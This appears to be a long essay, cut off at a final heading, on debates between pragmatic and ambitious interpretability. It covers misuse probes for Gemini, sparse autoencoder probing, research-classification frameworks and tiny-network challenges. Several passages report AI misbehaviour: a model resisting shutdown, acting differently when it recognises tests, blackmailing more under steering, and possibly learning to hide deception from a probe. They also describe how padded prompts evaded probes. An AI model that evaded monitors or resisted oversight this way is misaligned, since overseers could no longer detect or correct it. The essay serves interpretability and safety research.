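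Improving the score directly can ruin the measurement. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved when it no longer recognised tests. If they had searched for the steering vector that caused the most misbehaviour, they would have learned little about the model. The announcement therefore recommends optimising the steering to suppress test recognition rather than to change the misbehaviour rate.

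Judging research by tasks doesn't make it applied, because a task doesn't need a practical use. The team says that people who only want a scientific understanding of networks can worry less about North Stars but should still test their insights on something objective. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse to test a theory of orbits is judging the theory by a task, and nobody would call that applied research.

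### Misuse probes for Gemini

Members of the team have also done clearly applied work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect when someone is asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Conmy proposed the project and Nanda advised on it.

A company could have a second language model read every request, but this might double its costs. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. Detecting harmful requests is still difficult because they look a lot like legitimate security work, which in turn looks a lot like ordinary programming, and because a single request to Gemini can run to about a million tokens.

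The simplest baseline was a linear probe that scores each token and takes the average:

*score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *xⱼ* is the activation at token *j*, and *w* is the probe's set of learned weights. If an attacker attaches a short harmful request to a huge body of harmless code, averaging over all the tokens dilutes the request's effect on the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts like this, and the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

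They therefore designed probes that look for the most suspicious part of the text. The one they selected slides a window of ten tokens along the request, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest:

*score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)*

where *vⱼ* is the score of token *j* and *αⱼ* is its weight. This probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, although the researchers had trained it entirely on shorter requests. Taking a maximum also creates more opportunities for a false alarm, and one of their other designs flagged 82% of harmless long requests.

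The researchers compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. In the table, "disguised attacks" are requests that a model rewrote as part of a story. The overall error is a weighted average in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long requests flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
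|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

In Kramár and colleagues' own results, one version of their probe had an overall error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro, although they write at one point that it outperforms all the language models. The stronger case for probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash, the pair made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone for about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this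 work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Judging by the figures for disguised attacks, these probes won't stop a determined attacker.

The project also produced some general knowledge. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and found that picking the best of the 100 typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points, while changing the design reduced it from 6.4% to 2.5%. Training an attention probe directly on long requests worked too, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. They also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the ones that score well. It tested about 2,500 probe designs, and the two the researchers chose for comparison both relied on something like taking a maximum.

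All of this is knowledge about building probes. It explains almost nothing about how Gemini represents a cyberattack or uses that information. But other developers can use this knowledge, and so could someone who wanted to detect deception in a future model.

The team's distinction is therefore less clear than it first appears. Kramár and colleagues couldn't measure what Google cares about, which is how the probes will handle future user inputs. They used proxies here too, such as programming questions padded with public code and conversations written by a model, and these carried the same danger. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write disguised attacks, some of its prompts became so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted the missing responses as successes.

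Pragmatic and applied work both use proxies, as almost every engineering project does, but they differ in what the proxies stand for. The Gemini tests stand for a problem Google has now, while the team's proxy tasks usually stand for a problem with models that don't exist yet. If someone ran the same Gemini experiments to find out whether probes are a promising way to monitor future models, the experiments would no longer be applied interpretability by the team's account.

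### The OECD's categories

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to compiling statistics on research and development, divides this work into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for "a specific, practical aim or objective". Experimental development draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, to create or improve products and processes. The main criterion for distinguishing them is the expected use of the results. The manual also suggests considering how soon the results will be used and how wide the range of uses is.

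The manual doesn't discuss interpretability, and the team doesn't use the manual's categories, so classifying their projects takes some judgement. The Gemini work seems to combine two types. Comparing probe designs was applied research, and preparing probes for a product was experimental development. The OECD expects such overlap and allows people to divide a project between types.

Many pragmatic projects would count as applied research under the OECD's definition, even though the team doesn't call them applied interpretability. The practical aim doesn't have to be a present-day one, and stopping future models from acting differently under test is a fairly specific practical aim. A project that seeks understanding can also be applied research. One of the manual's examples is studying how the spam business works, and what motivates spammers, to find ways of reducing spam. The Gemini shutdown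 study is similar, because the researchers wanted to know why the model resisted so they could better tell real misalignment from confusion.

Other pragmatic projects fit what the OECD calls oriented basic research. Researchers do this work without a specific use in mind, but they expect it to produce a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Venhoff and Arcuschin's study of what models learn from reasoning training is a good candidate. The team's old goal of complete reverse-engineering probably fits too, since the team had always hoped it would eventually help AGI go well.

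The manual also excludes "reverse engineering" from research and development, but the reason for the exclusion doesn't apply to mechanistic interpretability. The OECD is thinking of firms that take apart an existing product to learn something that isn't new, whereas nobody already knows the algorithms inside a trained network.

### Stokes's two questions

Donald Stokes, in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), rejected the idea that basic and applied research are opposites. The engineer Vannevar Bush had made that division influential in a report on American science after the Second World War. Stokes proposed asking two separate questions: is the research a quest for fundamental understanding, and do considerations of use inspire it? Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, reproduces the resulting table, which has this form:

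| | Not inspired by use | Inspired by use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Doesn't seek it** | No name; Stokes mentions a field guide to birds | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Pasteur laid the foundations of microbiology while working on practical problems. His work doesn't fit well on a single scale from basic to applied, because it would have to be near both ends.

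The Gemini probes are closer to Edison's cell. The reasoning study looks more like Pasteur's work, although people could disagree about whether learning when a model backtracks is "fundamental". Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads could also go in Pasteur's cell, since they hoped it would eventually help people understand frontier models. Pragmatic and ambitious researchers can therefore both do use-inspired basic research. They differ in how closely they tie each project to its use and how soon they expect evidence that it is working.

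Stokes didn't rank the cells or recommend that governments favour one, so his scheme doesn't imply that Pasteur's cell is the best place for the field. Klahr thinks people usually misread Stokes as ranking it highest. Stokes also described research moving between cells, so a pure application can lead to fundamental knowledge, and vice versa.

### Why research can be both applied and mechanistic

"Applied" describes what research is for, while "mechanistic", in its technical senses, describes how researchers study a model or what kind of explanation they give. The OECD makes a similar distinction when it classifies types of research by their expected use and fields of research mostly by their content, including their methods. It draws no conclusion about interpretability, but the same reasoning suggests that a project can be both applied and mechanistic.

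Suppose a company's model keeps revealing customers' addresses. Engineers trace the circuit responsible, confirm it with causal interventions, and edit the weights to stop the leak. Their work is applied because it fixes a present problem, and it is mechanistic even in the narrow technical sense. A linguist who prompts the same model out of curiosity about how it handles grammar does research that is neither applied nor mechanistic. The Gemini probes are applied, and they are mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one.

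A mechanistic finding can also become useful after the research is over. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the linguist Christopher Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That later use didn't turn Olsson and colleagues' study of induction heads into applied research, because the OECD classifies research by the use people expected when they did it.

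Whether pragmatic interpretability is "merely applied" therefore doesn't determine whether it is mechanistic, so the team's reply that it isn't merely applied doesn't show that it is mechanistic.

Some people also think that improving a model falls outside interpretability by definition. Potts replies that this definition is too narrow, since the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. His view conflicts with the Google DeepMind team's definition, which puts steering for control in a separate category. Potts admits that a narrow definition can affect how people see and fund the field, but doesn't think it threatens the intellectual project.

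### Actionable interpretability

Safety researchers aren't the only ones who want interpretability to be useful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Wiegreffe, argue that the field should judge its work partly by what people can do with it. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action here is a decision people wouldn't have made without the insight.

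Orgad and colleagues rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a vague remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action helps. Early circuit analysis scores low on both, though Orgad and colleagues consider such exploratory work essential for the field because others can build on it. Methods for editing facts stored in a model score high on both, as does a study that recovered new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players.

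Orgad and colleagues blame the field's limited influence partly on its incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without demonstrating an application. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. This is only weak evidence about the field, because reviewers at such a workshop were looking for this problem. More worryingly, they cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do.

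This view has a lot in common with the team's, including the insistence on simple baselines and realistic models. The main difference is that an action is the benefit of the research, while success on a proxy task is evidence about the research. If researchers predict that removing a direction will stop a model from refusing requests, and it does, they have passed a proxy task. Their insight becomes actionable when someone can use it to decide something else, such as how to train a model that is harder to jailbreak.

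The actions also don't need any connection to AGI. If a radiologist learns that a model relied on an irrelevant feature and stops trusting its diagnosis, that counts as acting on an interpretability insight, but the team would ask what North Star it served.

The shutdown study does well by this standard because it proposed an exact change to the prompt and tested it. The misuse probes guide an obvious action, but they may not count as actionable interpretability, because Orgad and colleagues' definition covers only work that aims to explain or analyse a model, and Kramár and colleagues mainly wanted to classify requests. Their project may still be applied interpretability in the team's sense.

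### Ngo and Shah on engineering and science

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chooses projects. He thought asking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years would steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

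Ngo then contrasted science-type with engineering-type approaches to making models more aligned. He gave two signs of a science-type approach: it could help people understand something fundamental about intelligence, and if it is going to work, they will know in advance. He thought ambitious interpretability was aiming for this, while pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering. He accepted that engineering could reduce the risk from AI, but said this would involve "getting lucky" in a way he would rather not rely on.

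He also worried that pragmatic work would drift away from alignment altogether. A project that stops models from acting differently in tests could help engineers fix a misaligned model, but it could also end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental approaches. He listed several kinds of work, including monitoring a model's chain of thought, that he thought could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could confirm this beforehand. He also noted that Ngo's use of "engineering-type" includes much of what most people call science. Ngo agreed that he should be careful with the terms.

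Ngo's distinction therefore differs from the one between basic and applied research. A physicist who measures a new material's properties with no use in mind is doing basic research in the OECD's sense, but the equivalent study of a language model could easily be engineering-type in Ngo's. His main concern is whether a project could reveal something fundamental. Pasteur's career suggests that a practical aim doesn't prevent this, but he is one example and wasn't working under the team's rules about when to stop.

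They still disagreed about whether incremental work makes AI safer on average. Shah thought it substantially reduces risk overall, even though any particular project might backfire. Ngo was unsure whether a lot of safety work was good, bad or neutral, and named mechanistic interpretability as one of only about two areas that seemed robustly good. Neither offered evidence that could settle this. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples are weak evidence of how often curiosity pays off, and Shah was giving a general impression of how progress happens.

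Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers had set that aim aside to optimise more measurable results. He conceded that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

### Galileo and the two-week limit

Bau argued for curiosity with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. Bau compared these enormously useful lenses to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass. The next year Galileo built his own with lenses he ground from Murano glass, and soon increased its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate that they could use it to see ships fifty miles away, and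 the senators doubled his salary.

Galileo then turned his telescope from ships to the sky and saw moons orbiting Jupiter, which helped overturn the belief that everything revolves around the Earth. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people now have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart and inspect. He wants researchers to use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

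A reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, because he had spent years on the scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added more of this background to the post. The corrected story is compatible with the team's approach to exploration. Galileo was working on a question he already had reason to think important, with a new instrument that few people had used, and his observations could count for or against a theory. He had no practical goal, but he did depend on a practical trade, since without a market for spectacles he would have had no lenses to improve.

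The appendix to the announcement had already discussed whether the team was giving up breakthroughs for quick wins. One version of the worry is that basic science has a heavier tail, with a few projects accounting for most of its value. If one open-ended project in a hundred is worth a thousand ordinary ones, it makes sense to support all hundred, even if the other ninety-nine fail. A time limit then does serious harm only if it stops the exceptional project.

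The team thinks this "might be true". Its members disagree about how much priority to give curiosity-driven work, but agree that some of the field should ideally do it. They recommend less of it because many researchers already find it the most appealing, so there is probably too much of it. They also say that the hard part of research is working out which ideas are great, and that people are more likely to spend too long on a bad idea than to abandon a good one.

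The two-week limit is flexible. Researchers can treat it as a check-in and continue if they have ideas or see signs of progress. They can also stay with a difficult problem and try a new approach every two weeks. The main text is stricter and recommends that people who still have no proxy task extend the period only once. The team would allow longer for work with slower feedback, such as designing new architectures.

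One of the announcement's own examples counts against a strict limit. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character, which led to concrete tasks, such as using the direction to make a model harder to jailbreak. The Google DeepMind team accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It attributes the success to the researchers' unusually good judgement and early access to new models, advantages it doubts many readers have.

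That may be right, but the team can't easily check it, because nobody has a record of the projects that researchers dropped after two weeks or knows what would have become of them. The team also admits it can't easily tell how many people are still pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering. Its advice to move towards pragmatic work depends on a guess about what other researchers are doing, and the case for it would weaken if enough of them followed it.

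## Whether success on tasks shows understanding

The Google DeepMind team trusts tasks largely because of its experience without them. For much of 2024, it worked on sparse autoencoders, hoping they could turn any activation into a list of concepts people can read. Its scores improved, but according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it learned far more about the method by trying it on tasks.

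### What the scores measured

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *x* as

*x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Each *d* is the direction that stands for one feature, each *f* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. In one common design, training tries to minimise the average of

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)*

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The penalty on active features keeps the description sparse, since a list of 20 features is easier to read than a list of 2,000. Allowing more active features reduces the error, so researchers compared designs by their error at the same sparsity.

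Zero reconstruction error would have been a great result, but the team thought it highly unrealistic, and nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant. An autoencoder that loses a tenth of the activation might be losing only noise or a concept that a safety researcher needs.

Readability scores can mislead too. Researchers often have a language model write a label for each feature, test how well the label predicts when the feature is active, and average the results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of the team, described in 2025 how an absurd autoencoder could score well on this test. If it had 100,000 features and the activations had 4,000 dimensions, it could use 96,000 features to detect particular pairs of words and the other 4,000 to copy the activation unchanged. Almost all of its features would have excellent labels, even though the 4,000 that copy the activation would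 have none.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a test they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting requests with harmful intent, even when the user adds a jailbreak.

The researchers expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones that separate harmful from harmless requests only in the training data. They thought a probe restricted to a few readable autoencoder features would have to rely on relevant concepts such as danger or violence.

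The researchers used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The test on unfamiliar data had 3,850 examples from other datasets, some of which looked harmful but weren't. It also used two jailbreaks and two harmless rewordings that the probes had never seen. One rewording asked the model to repeat the text in capitals, which kept the alarming words but removed the harmful intent.

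The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that used only the best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe could fit the training data and handle new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

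The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. When tested on familiar data, a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar data it scored 0.048 lower, so testing on familiar data alone would have missed almost all of the loss.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports broadly similar results on many more datasets. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary methods on some of them, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't consistently improve on the ordinary methods by adding autoencoder probes. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two aren't fully independent. Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results from other researchers on steering, removing knowledge from models, and detecting deceptive behaviour.

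One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the wider study, thought the comparison was unfair because it used the same layer of the network for every task. If the model represents a concept with a few features at some other layer, that choice would hurt sparse probes much more than ordinary ones.

These results are good evidence that someone who wants to detect harmful requests should use a linear probe, but much weaker evidence about what the model represents. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent might not consist of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have failed. The autoencoder might also have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it might have represented accidental patterns just as clearly as the relevant concepts, so the sparse probe was no more likely to use the relevant ones. By the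 end, the researchers were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

While preparing the same experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to be a feature for question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, while the harmless collection included questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harmful intent. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before they ran the comparison. Doing so probably made the linear probes look better than they would have without the autoencoder's help.

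Autoencoders are useful for finding flaws in datasets, but simpler tools may also work. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by, for example, looking at which texts activated a linear probe most strongly.

A few results on classification are positive as well. Researchers at Anthropic found that autoencoder probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, because they could pick up evidence scattered throughout a request. The Google DeepMind team also cites a study in which autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, except when all the data was in English.

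The team was most impressed by discoveries made with sparse autoencoders and closely related methods, which revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing and that they sometimes plan ahead. The team also lists extracting a hidden goal, but that example is weaker because the autoencoder may have worked partly as a search engine. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

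It therefore gave autoencoder research a lower priority but did not abandon the method. Work from 2026 mostly fits this judgement, including the steering benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite. But a disappointing score on steering or classification is weak evidence about a method's value for discovery, as a commenter on the probing results also pointed out. A method can describe a model's concepts accurately even if they aren't the concepts that people want to detect.

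### When a prediction tests an explanation

The team tells people who care about understanding that tasks can test it directly. Researchers can use an explanation to make a prediction that could turn out false, then check it. For example, they might write an input designed to fool the model, or find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a behaviour. The team's study of refusal, which removed a single direction, was a test of this kind.

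The team asks researchers not to describe these checks only in interpretability terms. It considers "this feature affects the output and seems to represent awareness of being tested" worse evidence than "steering with a vector built from prompts about testing makes the model blackmail people more often". Someone who doubts that features mean anything can still check how often the model blackmails people.

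This is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation be falsifiable. But how much a successful prediction supports an explanation depends on how likely the same result would have been if the explanation were wrong. In terms of odds,

*odds after success = odds before × P(success if right) / P(success if wrong)*

Suppose researchers think an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that the predicted result has a 90% chance of happening if the explanation is right. If the chance is only 10% when the explanation is wrong, success raises the odds that the explanation is right to nine to one. If the chance is 90% either way, success is no evidence for the explanation.

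The team makes a similar point about the study of whether models recognise people and things. Many methods can find a steering vector that disrupts a model's tendency to answer "I don't know", but this result was more interesting because the features came from a search that made no reference to that tendency.

An intervention can also work when the explanation behind it is wrong. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, describes an image classifier that detects dog heads. The layer just before the dog-head detector has only separate detectors for things like snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer can still predict very accurately whether a picture contains a dog head, so researchers might wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head detector.

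Testing the probe's direction with an intervention might not correct the mistake. Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer's activation is (snout, fur, eyes), so a dog gives (1, 1, 1), and that the probe's direction points equally along all three. Removing this direction turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0), and the network stops recognising dogs. The researchers predicted this result, so their explanation appears to have passed the test.

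The same edit would change the activation for a picture of a fur coat from (0, 1, 0) to (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓), so the network also becomes worse at recognising fur. If the layer had a separate dog-head feature, removing only that feature would have left the coat's activation unchanged. The researchers needed a prediction that differs between the two explanations. The team considered a similar possibility for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 steering but doesn't think it explains the result.

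Successful predictions can be good evidence of understanding, especially when they rule out the most plausible alternative explanations. A success is enough to show that an intervention is useful, but to learn why it worked, researchers have to choose predictions that distinguish between the rival explanations.

### Gao's case for ambitious interpretability

Four days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presented as his personal opinion. He thinks that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model might be scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the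 results can add up to a misleading picture. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once.

He also expects AGI to be very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working than developers who only know that it works, like someone who fixes software by toggling settings until the problem goes away.

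Gao agrees with the Google DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, but he would get it by testing explanations directly. In one test, researchers use the written description of a feature to simulate when it should be active, then put the simulated values into the model to see whether the model still performs well. Another test checks whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. He admits that these tests have flaws and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available versions. Researchers use weaker versions in the meantime, and he wants the field to give more credit to people who adopt stricter ones, even if their results look less impressive.

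His main evidence comes from his own group's work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most of the weights are zero. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping good performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. They replaced everything outside a circuit with average values to show that the circuit was sufficient for its task. Disabling the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, which they took to show that the circuit was also necessary.

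Gao compares this with a 2022 study of how a language model identifies who receives something in a sentence, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit in that study had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and it left out a major type of component. His group's circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is impressive progress, but it comes partly from training models that are easier to explain, and the circuits being compared perform different tasks.

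Finding a sufficient and necessary circuit doesn't show that people understand it. The tests show which components matter, but researchers could still misdescribe what those components compute, as they might with the dog-head probe. Gao says people can often fully understand one of the sparse circuits with a day's work. His test using simulated activations is meant to check descriptions of what the components compute.

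The most important part of Gao's case, that understanding will carry over to new models, has the least evidence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that the same isn't true of dense models, the kind people actually use. Gao guesses that his methods will extend to existing models, and his group has trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. But he accepts that the sparse approach can't scale to frontier models. He plans to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, and use what people learn from it to make an interpretable GPT-2.

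Potts's example of induction heads, which helped improve a different architecture, somewhat supports his argument. The Google DeepMind team is more doubtful, saying that much mechanistic interpretability work doesn't transfer well anyway and that it is hard to predict which findings will. It makes an exception for a few topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, including how networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

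A commenter on Gao's post questioned the goal itself, arguing that to be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate it, which involves far more detail than anyone can take in. If Gao's side settled for good but imperfect arguments, the commenter saw little reason to call the work "ambitious" instead of "pragmatic". The commenter still liked most of the research Gao recommends and thought it more likely to apply to very different future systems, so much of this disagreement is about how to describe the aim.

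### Networks with a few hundred parameters

Gao's plan depends on fully explaining small models before moving on to larger ones. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks, as a challenge to researchers with this aim. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters but failed.

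ARC judges an explanation by whether it lets researchers estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without relying on examples. ARC compares this method with running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes, to see which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computation.

In the simplest network that ARC explains in detail, the input is two numbers, *x₀* and *x₁*, and the network has to point to the smaller one. It has 10 parameters, including those for two hidden neurons. ARC's researchers understood it well enough to write a perfect version by hand, in which the neurons end up holding

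*h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀)*

*h₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁)*

If the numbers are 3 and 5, then *h₁* is 2 and *h₂* is 0, and the network chooses the 3.

The trained network does almost the same thing, but for some inputs it weights the two numbers slightly differently, by about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by running examples would have taken tens of thousands of them.

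ARC's definition of full understanding is stricter. It counts how many bits of surprising information about the weights the explanation relies on, adds any surprise that remains about the accuracy, and compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the network. An explanation shouldn't rely on more coincidences than training had to create. For the two-number network, the total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough. Checking every case separately works for this network, but the number of cases grows exponentially in deeper networks.

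The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and others use the largest number that remains when a particular input is left out. Using this idea, the researchers built their own network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match most of its neurons to those in the handmade version, so they still didn't know how the trained network does the task.

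ARC says it would be a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does. In 2026, it launched a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The contest begins with networks whose weights are random because, according to AIcrowd, making such estimates for trained networks is "remarkably hard". ARC already has methods that beat sampling when random networks are very wide, but they break down as the networks get deeper. It is offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods.

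All this is strong evidence that nobody is close to fully understanding a large language model. It is weaker evidence against Gao's research, because ARC's standard is much stricter than showing that a circuit is sufficient and necessary. The account of the five neurons already describes part of a mechanism, and it was useful enough to suggest a better network. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible.

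ARC's work also shows that ambitious research can have an objective task. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, introduces the conjecture that anything people can estimate by random sampling can be estimated at least as well from a network's structure. A summary of the talk suggests that this conjecture could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability with a direct link to practical value. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability", presumably because an algorithm would do most of the reasoning and people might not be able to follow it.

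### The trap of two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that judging interpretability by tasks will gradually displace understanding as a goal. It imagines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether they improved a chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives people. A project can do well on either without doing well on the other. The post warns that a field trying to keep both will end up keeping only the second, because an improved measure is easier to recognise as progress.

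According to the post, comparison with black-box methods makes this worse, because researchers who study internals must do that extra work and still compete with researchers who don't. The post suggests that its main example, the natural language autoencoder, may eventually fail on both measures because its descriptions are untraceable and sometimes false.

The sparse autoencoder results show how this could happen. If Smith and colleagues had looked only at the probes' scores, they would have had little reason to keep the tool that found the question marks. They kept it because they had noticed that it was good at something else, and the post is right that a single score would not have shown this.

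Simple baselines also help researchers find out whether they have understood anything. If a method that involves no insight does just as well on a task, success was likely even if the explanation was wrong, so it is only weak evidence for the explanation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes most studies of sparse autoencoders for evaluating them on measures like reconstruction error instead of comparing them with standard alternatives. Without such comparisons, researchers could easily credit their theories with successes that had nothing to do with them.

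The team considers it crucial to compare a project's method with simpler ones if the method is the contribution, but if the contribution is understanding, the researchers mainly have to confirm a non-trivial prediction. In the study of what reasoning training teaches a model, for example, the team didn't think it very important whether another way of comparing the two models would have worked better.

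This is a reasonable answer, but it addresses the criticism for only part of the work. New methods still have to compete with black-box baselines, so the criticism applies to much of what the team values most. The team would probably accept this, because it would rather people used a simpler method if one works.

### Proxies that stop working

Any measure can lose its value when people try too hard to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team warns about this and tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks. It says they should ask how someone could succeed at the task without getting closer to the North Star, what they would miss by looking only at the score, and what happens on different data. If the task no longer tracks the North Star, the team says, they should change it or choose another.

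Researchers can also make a task more realistic by adding restrictions. For example, if the North Star is interpreting a superhuman AI whose answers people can't reliably judge, researchers could forbid themselves to read the current model's answers and show them only to a weaker model. The team thinks it is usually better to wait on some problems. It considers deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words extremely important, but is too unsure what such models will look like to choose a good task now.

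These are sensible habits, but they don't show when a proxy has failed. The problem is hardest where the North Star concerns future models, because nobody can yet compare success on the task with success at the real goal. Ambitious researchers face a similar problem. Gao expects people to replace his measures as scores rise and flaws are found.

A commenter on Gao's post also warned that the model might change in response to the measurement. If developers train a model to avoid triggering a deception probe, it may learn to hide the evidence from the probe and keep deceiving people. Using the probe only to choose between training methods should slow this down but may not prevent it. The commenter thought that a deeper understanding of the model would be harder to evade and would help developers fix the cause of the problem instead of suppressing the signal. That is plausible, but nobody understands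 a frontier model well enough to try it.

### Leaving the task until last

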